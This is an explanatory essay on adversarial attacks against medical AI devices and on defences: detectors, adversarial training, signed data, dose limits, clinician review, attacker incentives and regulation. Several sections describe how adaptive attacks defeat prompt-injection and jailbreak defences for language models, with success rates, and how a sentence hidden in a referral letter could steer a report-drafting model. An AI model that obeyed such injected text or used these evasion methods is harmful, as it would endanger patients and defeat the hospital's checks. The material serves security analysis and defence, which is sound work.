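The search would take far too long for the classifier to be a usable defence, but the classifier can help check claims about detectors. A detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 can be turned into a slow classifier that handles 90% at 4/255, while the best known classifier at the time handled about 79%. Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

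This does not prove that good detectors are impossible, since a detector might exploit the computation that makes the classifier slow. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the main limit seems to be a shortage of training data. The theorem also applies only to detectors that must withstand every change within a given distance. Ma and colleagues tested their detector against only four known attacks, so their results do not conflict with the theorem.

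### Ten attacked scans in a million

Even a detector that no attacker can evade may be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital network takes one million scans a year and attackers alter ten of them. The detector catches 99% of attacked scans and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a year, it produces about

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 real hits and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Staff would get 27 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the first attack.

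The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a maker would need to run the detector on about 300,000 clean scans without a false alarm. The largest test set for the medical detectors that Ma and colleagues studied had 2,129 images, and the skin set had 107. An AUC near 100% on sets of this size is weak evidence of how a detector would perform across a million scans.

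The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. If a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, a false alarm wastes perhaps a minute. A closed-loop insulin system cannot safely ignore 1% of its readings, so each false alarm is itself a risk.

### Defences that failed against informed attackers

Many defences have looked strong until someone tested them with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, many of which failed even against attackers who did not know which detector was in use.

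In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model reads the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker can still find the model's errors by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. Using methods like this, the researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

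Four of the 98 defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard get less than 2% of attacked images right, although two of the four come from papers that leading conferences accepted.

A defence can keep most of its robustness under an adaptive attack. An adversarially trained model with a filter called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on RobustBench's standard attacks, the highest figure on the CIFAR-10 list. An attack that took the filter into account lowered this to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place. Bunzel's comparison still uses the 75.28% figure.

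### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers who defend language models have often repeated the mistakes made with images. Many had tested their defences only against fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues designed or adjusted an attack for each of 12 published defences. Ten of these target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules.

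| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
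| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. It failed against new ones, which fits earlier findings that training image classifiers on attacks prepared in advance does not generalise. Adversarial training works better on images because the developer searches for a new attack on the current model at every training step.

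Keeping MELON's design secret gave it little protection. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

The attackers in these tests had far more freedom than most people who might target a medical device. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked detectors, their search program could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends a single referral letter to a hospital gets no such feedback. The experiments also involved general tasks, such as managing email and calendars, and used no medical records.

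Developers have improved their models since then. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in coding tasks had a reported success rate of 0.41%. That is far below the rates in the table, but the tests are not comparable, and some attacks still worked. Some attacks also got past the 2026 defence by Sakib and colleagues.

### Careless attackers and determined ones

None of these defences disproves premise 4, but a defence that fails against the best attackers can still stop others. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence that blocks unsophisticated attacks. The same probably holds for medical images. Ma and colleagues found that detectors trained on one standard attack also recognised the three others they tried, so detectors might well catch someone who ran published attack software on a hospital's scans without adapting it.

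Evading a detector also makes an attack less likely to succeed. Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the design of an eye-disease classifier but not its parameters. The standard attack changed the result 83% of the time, compared with 68% for the version designed to evade detectors. The attacker would have to suspect that a detector was there before trying to evade it.

Adversarial training also makes attacks harder, because the attacker needs larger changes to achieve the same effect. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people as well. As models improve, an attacker may therefore have to change what a scan appears to show. That would be closer to forging the scan, which no improvement to the model can prevent.

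## Defences built around the model

Measures outside the model can sometimes protect even against forgery. A hospital can stop outsiders from altering data, and a manufacturer can limit what a device does with a wrong result. Most of these measures work without recognising an adversarial input, so an attacker gains little by making the input more subtle.

### Signed and authenticated data

To sign an image, a scanner uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file, then attaches the code to it. The receiving software checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. An intruder in the image archive who lacks the secret key therefore cannot paint in a tumour or add faint noise without the software rejecting the file. Similar codes can protect glucose readings sent to a phone and commands sent to a pump. According to the FDA's summary, the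 Tandem Mobi pump can communicate securely with dosing software and confirm the commands it receives.

A valid signature doesn't show that the content is right. A clinic's system would sign a referral letter that contained a hidden sentence, and an ECG monitor would sign a trace that already contained electrical pulses like those Ono and colleagues added at the sensor.

The machine that signs the data may also be compromised. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice reporting that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. An attacker who controlled the computer attached to a retinal camera could alter photographs and still give them a valid signature. Signing inside the camera would be safer, but hospitals keep large machines for many years, and older ones may not support it. Software that rejects every unsigned file would also block unsigned files that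 patients bring on disc from other clinics.

Signatures may also become less secure over time. Chase and colleagues warn that a powerful enough quantum computer could break today's widely used public-key methods, including those for signatures. Replacements exist, but they may need more memory and longer messages, which is a problem for small implanted devices.

### A second source of evidence

A device can compare a reading with one from another instrument. In the protocol for *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a trial of automated insulin delivery, participants check the sensor against a finger-prick test before breakfast and the evening meal. They recalibrate the sensor if it reads more than 3.0 mmol/L (about 54 mg/dL) above the finger-prick result.

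This check would catch the false reading of 300, which is 190 above the true value. An attacker who knew the rule could instead raise the reading by 50, which would add one unit to the dose in the earlier example. They could also wait until after the evening check and have all night before the next one. The check therefore limits how large a false reading can be at certain times of day, and how long a larger one can last.

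A second instrument helps most if an attacker has to compromise it separately. If an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying each of two readings, and the attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying both is 1%. If both readings pass through the same compromised phone, the chance of falsifying both may still be 10%. Two sensors of the same brand could share a Bluetooth flaw, so they may protect less than a sensor and a separate finger-prick meter.

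The device also needs a safe fallback for when the two sources disagree. In the trial, the pump returns to a preprogrammed rate of insulin within 30 minutes if it loses the sensor's readings. A closed-loop device with such a fallback can reject a suspicious reading without cutting off the wearer's insulin. An attacker could still trigger the fallback, but this would make treatment less precise, which is usually much less dangerous than a large overdose.

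For scans, a second source is harder to get. Another X-ray means more radiation, and an earlier one may predate the disease.

### Least privilege

Chase and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, under which each component has only the access it needs for its task. A model that drafts radiology reports needs to read one patient's record and write one draft. If the software gives it no way to open other records, order drugs or send email, a sentence hidden in a referral letter cannot make it do any of these things. The model may still write that a diseased lung is normal, because it needs to be able to write the report.

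The principle helps least where the necessary access is itself dangerous. A closed-loop insulin controller is useless unless it can deliver insulin.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Some language-model systems need several powers at once. A doctor might ask an assistant to summarise a referral letter and send the summary to the patient's cardiologist, which requires access to both the record and the hospital's email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for such systems. In all six, untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it.

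One way to achieve this is to have a model write a program before it sees the letter. Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the doctor's request, the program could be:

1. Fetch the letter.
2. Have a second model, which has no access to email or records, summarise it.
3. Send the summary to the cardiologist.

Ordinary software then carries out these steps. The model that chose them never reads the letter, so a sentence hidden there cannot add a fourth step or change the recipient, though it can still change the summary.

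A fixed program is awkward when the next step depends on what the letter contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything the model produces after reading untrusted text is also labelled untrusted. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules and blocks the action if the rules forbid it. To keep the main model's output trusted, FIDES stores untrusted text where the model can refer to it by name without reading it. A second model can read the text and, if necessary, be limited to answering yes or no.

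Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on simulated office tasks. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when not under attack.

| System | Email and calendar | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
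| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The loss is large, though it was smaller with a stronger model, and models have improved a great deal since. Detectors can cause just as large a loss without offering a guarantee. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one detector cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4% and still let some attacks through.

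The guarantee depends on the labels and rules being correct. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which people write the rules and others in which a language model derives them from the user's request. In the second kind, software may strictly enforce a rule that the model got wrong.

These designs also leave the content of the text largely unprotected. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the second model to produce an empty summary. They note that a stricter rule could require the content of a message to be trusted too, but then the assistant could not send a summary of an outside letter. A bad summary may be a minor failure for an office assistant, but software that drafts radiology reports exists to produce text, and its main danger is a false "no abnormality".

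Restricting the format of the model's output can help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor or a medical database. If the model can only fill in a fixed form, with no free text, it cannot pass on an injected instruction. The instruction can still make the model tick the wrong box, and the doctor loses any detail that the form doesn't cover. Another of their examples is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by displaying passages from the official leaflet. The patient then sees only the leaflet's own words, but a manipulated model could leave out the passage about who must not take the drug.

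### A limit on the dose

When the device's output is a number, the maker can set a maximum. In the earlier example, a false reading of 300 mg/dL led a dosing app to advise 3.8 units, a dangerous overdose for someone whose glucose was really 110. If the app can never advise more than one unit, the predicted result is

110 − 1 × 50 = 60 mg/dL.

This is still hypoglycaemia, but the person can usually correct it with something sugary. The limit works even if the app does not detect that the reading is false.

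The same limit slows treatment when a reading of 300 is accurate. One unit lowers glucose only to 250, and a full correction takes four doses. If the app waits three hours between doses, the last comes nine hours after the first.

A limit of one unit isn't safe for everyone either. If someone's true glucose were 80, one unit would take it to 30, which is an emergency. A limit of 0.2 units would take it no lower than 70, but would be almost useless to someone whose glucose really was 300.

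Repeated doses are a further problem. *AIDCare*, a prototype system for managing diabetes, calculates a dose with a maximum and subtracts the insulin that is still active from earlier doses. Leaving out meals, and with the numbers from the example, its formula is

dose = min(1, max(0, (reading − 110) / 50 − active insulin)).

Suppose a closed-loop device used this formula every five minutes while an attacker held the reading at 300. If we ignore the little insulin that wears off in that time, the device would deliver 1, 1, 1 and 0.8 units. The total is again 3.8 units, so the limit would delay the full overdose by only 15 minutes.

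The device therefore also needs a limit on total active insulin. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, report that some systems have one, and propose adjusting it for fasting and for the hours after a meal. However, the controller in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* calculates its limit from the difference between measured and target glucose. In the example, that limit would be zero at the true reading and 3.8 units at the false one, so the attack would raise both the dose and the limit.

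That controller has a second limit, which does not depend on glucose. During the day, it can deliver at most four times the person's background rate, the steady supply they need even without food. For someone who needs one unit an hour, this still allows three extra units an hour.

GlucOS, the experimental insulin system, allows a trained model more freedom. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct dosing methods deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing. They therefore let the model deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin more than a simple formula would have delivered by that point. If the model predicts a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose production helps use up the surplus over the next three hours. This is a sensible limit on a bad model, but a false sensor reading would raise the limit too, so a fixed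 maximum is still necessary.

A long attack can cause harm despite a fixed maximum on active insulin, because the device can deliver another unit once the first has worn off. But the delay gives the person several hours to notice symptoms or do a finger-prick test, and a daily maximum can limit the total dose.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Clinician review should be an excellent defence against adversarial inputs, because by definition a competent reader of the same data would interpret them correctly. It is weaker against forgery, and radiologists shown altered mammograms missed many of them. Review also works only if the clinician examines the data and is not swayed by the device's answer.

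A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests this influence can be strong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated and made many more errors than a good product would, so these results may not carry over to ordinary practice.

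A study with real software found a smaller effect. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program. Where the program wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers confidently rated the vessel as normal 63% of the time without the program and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases.

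Kim and colleagues did not include scans on which the program missed an aneurysm, the kind of mistake an attacker would want if the aim were to hide disease. Many of their readers worried little about such misses because they assumed the maker had designed the program to find everything. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI did miss some abnormalities, and readers followed it in 70% of those cases.

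Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those given only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given deliberately flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the flawed advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by about 23 percentage points.

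Showing physicians the model's reasoning may not help, because the explanation comes from the same altered data as the answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer on physicians.

Warnings from other models can help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The errors in this study were in the advice. If an attacker had instead altered the patient's record, the three other models might have made errors too.

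Over-reliance is not inevitable. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as from a person. It may also help if clinicians settle on their own answer before they see the device's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first interpreted X-rays alone, and wrong AI feedback then lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points. The comparison with Dratsch and colleagues is loose because the tasks and readers differed. Reading first also gives up some of the time savings that make these products attractive. The readers in the aneurysm study, who looked at the AI's marks first, took an average of 136 seconds per scan instead of 179.

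Some doctors argue that human review can make care worse. According to a JAMA essay from August 2026, reported by Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. That may be true for ordinary patients, and most of the reader studies found that correct AI results helped. But average accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to performance under attack, when the model may be wrong every time.

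A reviewer protects the patient from an adversarial input mainly by having evidence that the attack did not affect, or affected differently. A radiologist who opens the original scan has such evidence, because faint noise that fools a model leaves the tumour visible. So does a patient who does a finger-prick test before injecting insulin. A doctor who approves a dose after seeing only the false glucose reading lacks this evidence, as does one who signs a summary without opening the chart. Reviewers may also fail to act on good evidence. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had categorised a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

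### Guarantees that hold for any input

A fixed limit on output holds for any input because the software that enforces it does not use the input. If separate code rejects every command above one unit, no attack on the data can make an insulin pump exceed that limit, although an attacker who can rewrite the code can remove it. Such code can be short enough to verify mathematically. Venugopalan and colleagues reduced a core dosing function from 1,192 lines in an existing open-source system to 25, and proved the new version correct. The guarantee covers how much insulin the pump delivers, but the insulin's effect on the patient still depends on their true glucose, their sensitivity to insulin and what they have eaten.

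Signatures and the rules in systems such as FIDES offer narrower guarantees. A signature prevents undetected changes after signing, as long as the key stays secret and the signing method remains unbroken. The rules can stop untrusted text from triggering a forbidden action, as long as the labels are correct. Plausibility checks and clinician review make harm less likely but offer no guarantee.

None of these measures disproves premise 4, because adversarial inputs can still produce wrong results within the limits. How much risk remains depends on the kind of output. A maker can cap a dose, but it can't rule out "cancer" or "no cancer", because each is the right answer for some patients. For a diagnosis, the hospital can only restrict how the result is used, for example by requiring a radiologist to read every scan within four hours, whatever the software reports.

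## How likely a deliberate attack is

Premise 3 is that someone with a motive can influence a device's data and find inputs that fool it. Experiments show that skilled researchers can find such inputs, but not whether anyone else would try. Nobody has the data to estimate how likely that is. The available evidence consists of arguments about who would gain from an attack, a nearly empty record of incidents, and a large collection of malfunction reports that was not designed to detect attacks.

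### Who would gain from a wrong result

Many people who could gain from an attack don't have to break into a system, because they supply its data as part of their work. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, starts with the example of American medical billing. Doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and insurers decide whether to pay, increasingly with the help of models that look for fraud. Doctors and hospitals therefore write the model's input and profit when it doesn't flag their claims.

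Many healthcare providers already tailor the information they submit to insurers. In upcoding, a provider bills for a related but more expensive service than the one it performed. Some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. The article also describes a milder practice, in which providers choose accurate codes that insurers are more likely to accept. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination, and suggested billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

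Finlayson and colleagues expect these habits to become more sophisticated as insurers ask for images and text to support claims. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a melanoma classifier had flagged the photograph, a dishonest clinic might first send forged inputs, such as pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then began checking that each picture came from the right patient, the clinic could switch to adversarial inputs, either by adding faint noise to a genuine picture or by trying different camera angles until the classifier reported cancer. Choosing an angle is harder to call fraud because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

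An insurer's fraud detector is not a medical device, so the billing motive applies to a device only when payment depends on that device's result, as it does with the melanoma classifier.

A company testing a new drug could gain far more from altering a few files. The FDA had expressed interest in letting algorithms measure the outcomes of clinical trials. If it allowed this, a sponsor could add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that the algorithm measured an improvement. Finlayson and colleagues point out that some sponsors might do this to "adjust" a borderline result for a product that could save lives.

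They also imagine a doctor who is certain a patient needs an opioid but expects the insurer's risk model to reject the prescription. The doctor might write "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse", terms that mean much the same to a human reader. A patient who wants a drug from a prescribing chatbot, like the one Mindgard manipulated, has a similar motive.

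Extortionists usually have to break in first, which is often feasible. Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical devices, with public exploits available for 160 of the vulnerabilities. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno imagines an attacker who corrupts a small percentage of a hospital's data and then sells the list of which data are real. This hypothetical attack would work better with forgeries than with faint noise, because a hospital has less reason to pay if its radiologists can still read every scan.

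An attacker who wants to harm one particular person faces the hardest task. They would have to get the right false data to that patient's device at the right time, without anyone noticing before the device or the patient acts on the data.

### Cheaper ways to cheat

Clinics, doctors and trial sponsors who might want to fool a medical AI have easier ways to cheat. A clinic can change a billing code in seconds without knowing anything about machine learning, a doctor can overstate a patient's pain, and a trial sponsor can leave out inconvenient patients. Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

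Someone who needs a false scan can generate one with AI instead of altering a real one. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or another AI tool. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes before they learned the purpose of the study. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, warned that people could use fabricated fractures in lawsuits. A forgery suits that purpose better than an adversarial input because the image has to convince human experts.

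Extortionists already have a method that works in ransomware. Healthcare in Europe's report on new American security guidelines for imaging departments is headlined *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reports that another British hospital trust has confirmed the theft of patient data in a 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory company. The attackers did not need to fool a model. Finlayson made a similar point about murder in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019): "There's way more effective ways to kill a person".

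This objection is convincing for now but less so as a prediction, because it depends on relative costs, which could change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic would spend $20,000 developing an attack on the melanoma classifier and almost nothing altering each picture, while swapping a picture by hand would cost $5 in staff time. Swapping would be cheaper for the first 4,000 claims. A single clinic is unlikely to make that many, though a national chain might. If the attack cost only $500 to develop, it would pay for itself after 100 claims.

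AI systems are likely to make attacks easier to develop. Mitra and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to search the research literature for attacks on the type of model in a given device. It found relevant attacks for four of the five FDA-authorized devices they tried. An attacker would still have to turn a published attack on a similar model into one that works on the product, but finding the published attack used to take some expertise. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tests how well AI agents can assess the security of clinical models, including how easily altered inputs can fool the models. If an agent can find such weaknesses for a hospital, a fraudster could presumably use one to find them too.

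However, AI also makes forgery easier, as the fake X-rays show, so easier attacks alone would not make fraudsters prefer adversarial inputs. Better checking might, because an insurer that verifies which patient and camera each picture came from would catch swapped and invented pictures, but not a genuine photograph taken at an angle chosen to mislead the classifier. An auditor would find the right patient's mole, and in a borderline case the classifier's result might not look odd.

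A plausible record could also matter to someone who wants to harm one person, because an insulin overdose that followed a believable glucose reading might pass for a sensor fault. An attacker who cared more about avoiding suspicion than being sure of success might accept a less reliable method, though this is speculation.

Premise 3 is therefore most convincing when the person who supplies a device's data can get money or drugs from its results, and least convincing when an outsider would have to break into a hospital to achieve something that is easier to do another way.

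### The record of incidents

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) added in its summary of the article that such attacks had not yet had a significant impact outside research. As of early December 2026, no confirmed attack on a medical device in clinical use appears to have become public. The 2026 paper on AI auditors calls the financial incentives real, but its examples are still hypothetical.

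One anonymous web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claims otherwise, describing a "confirmed" attack at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England. According to the page, someone added the same pattern of faint noise to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks so that the software would miss signs of disease. The page cites no documents, and neither the NHS, the British device regulator nor the press appears to have publicly confirmed the attack.

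Some of the page's details are also hard to reconcile. It describes an attack that produced confident negative results, which should have pushed the software's scores towards zero. Yet the vendor supposedly noticed the attack because scores had moved to the middle of the range. A partly successful attack might have that effect, but the claim is too weak to count as a known case.

How much the lack of confirmed cases tells us depends on how often anyone would recognise an attack. Suppose that investigators would identify and publicise one attack in a hundred, independently of the others. After 300 attacks, the chance that none had become public would be

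0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

On that assumption, there have probably been fewer than 300 attacks. If investigators would identify half of all attacks, there have probably been fewer than five. If they would identify only one in 10,000, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Nobody knows what share they would identify, but it could be low, because an altered scan can look normal to everyone who opens it and the resulting error can look like any other software mistake.

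### Malfunction reports rarely establish a cause

Anyone looking for unrecognised attacks would naturally start with the FDA's adverse event database, where manufacturers, hospitals and patients report injuries and malfunctions. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), shows how little anyone can conclude from such reports. It examined the TruDi Navigation System, which no one alleges was attacked. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations.

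TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its seller announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. Reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people, and most allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing and claim that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the AI and any injury.

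The increase may be less alarming than it looks, because the figures don't include the number of operations in each period and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. To blame the AI, an investigator would need to know what position the software displayed, where the instrument was, and which part of the program caused the difference. To identify an attack, the investigator would also need the exact data the software received and an unaltered copy for comparison. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame on their own.

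Other devices present the same difficulty. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in the other cases.

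The number of reports is also a poor guide. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, the Dario glucose monitoring system had 275 reports, 231 of them classed as malfunctions, but many were due to user error, including one case of expired test strips. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. A device may have no reports because it is safe or because hospitals hardly use it.

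None of this is evidence that attacks have happened. It does mean that an attack could be in the database under another description.

### Ordinary bad data

A study of 266 reports to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021 traced 218 of them, or 82%, to data acquisition. In 203 of the 218, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical and other equipment faults, such as a scan that stopped midway. Most of these reports concerned a single model of mammography machine. Mitra and colleagues treat the percentage as support for their concern about injected false data, but the study supports that concern much less than the percentage suggests.

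The device received faulty data, such as images with artefacts or missing sections, in only 15 cases, about 6% of all the reports. These are the acquisition problems that most resemble an attack. The reports commonly described how someone had corrected the problem, for example by recalibrating the device, but not what had caused it. The study attributed another 25 events to errors in the algorithm, and a successful adversarial input might well be classified the same way.

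On the available evidence, ordinary faults are a more common danger than deliberate attacks, and manufacturers should deal with them first. Some of the measures that address faults also help against attacks. For example, a second glucose reading can reveal a failing sensor or a falsified value, and a dose limit reduces the harm from either.

Adversarial training is harder to justify on this evidence. Even in the most favourable case, its benefits outweigh the loss of accuracy only if attackers alter at least 3% of images, and nothing on record suggests a rate anywhere near that.

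Even if attacks are rarer than accidents, they can do as much harm. When a device captures no data, the fault is usually obvious, whereas an attacker chooses an error that matters and tries to hide it. Suppose that accidents spoil 1,000 results in a million, and one in a hundred of these seriously harms a patient, for a total of 10 patients. An attacker who altered only 20 results would also seriously harm 10 patients if half of the altered results each harmed one.

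Past accidents are a better guide to future accidents than years without a known attack are to future attacks. A sensor doesn't fail more often when its readings become valuable, but the incentive to manipulate a melanoma classifier could change as soon as an insurer starts paying according to its results, even if the software stays the same. This is one reason security assessors rate exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness, instead of estimating the probability of an attack.

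## When regulators accept a risk that cannot be removed

Device law does not require makers to remove every risk before they sell a product. Regulators allow X-ray machines, which expose patients to radiation, and insulin pumps, which can deliver a fatal dose. The maker of an AI-enabled device can therefore admit that adversarial inputs will remain possible and still get permission to sell it. But the maker must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is hard when nobody knows how often attacks will happen.

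### Residual risk and benefit

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A maker lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces any risk that exceeds limits it set in advance. The standard requires the maker to try a safer design first, then protective measures such as a dose limit, and finally warnings and training. The risk that remains after these steps is called residual risk.

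ISO 14971 sets no universal limit on residual risk. If a risk still exceeds the manufacturer's own limit and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefits of using the device. The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together.

Engineers often split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the chance that it then harms someone. For a falsified glucose reading, P1 is the chance that an attacker gets the reading into the device, and P2 is the chance that the resulting dose injures the patient. A maker can estimate P2 from simulations and medical knowledge and lower it with a dose limit, but there are no data for P1. When a maker cannot estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires the maker to list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate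 and control the risk.

A reviewer can sometimes judge the balance of benefit and risk without knowing P1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program for sorting head scans spares 60 patients a year from serious harm by getting them treated sooner, and that its ordinary errors seriously harm 20. If half of all successful attacks seriously harmed a patient, attackers would have to succeed 80 times a year to cancel the remaining benefit of 40. A reviewer who cannot say how many attacks will succeed may still be confident that fewer than 80 will. The same reasoning would count against a device that only saves its users a few minutes, because a handful of successful attacks could outweigh that benefit.

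The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter because it requires makers to reduce every risk as far as possible, including risks already below their own limits. It defines this as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Adversarial training that made a device noticeably less accurate for patients whose data nobody had tampered with would probably fail that condition, so the regulation would not require it. Digitally signing images inside the scanner costs money but does not make the diagnosis worse. The definition makes no exception for cost, so a maker would find it harder to justify leaving signatures out.

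The 510(k) route in the United States depends instead on comparison with an older product. According to the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, an AI-enabled device can count as equivalent to one without AI only if, among other things, it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Adversarial inputs arguably raise a different question, but only for the first AI-enabled device of its kind, because the older product had no learned decision boundary to attack. When later products use that device for comparison, they share its weakness, so it no longer counts as a difference.

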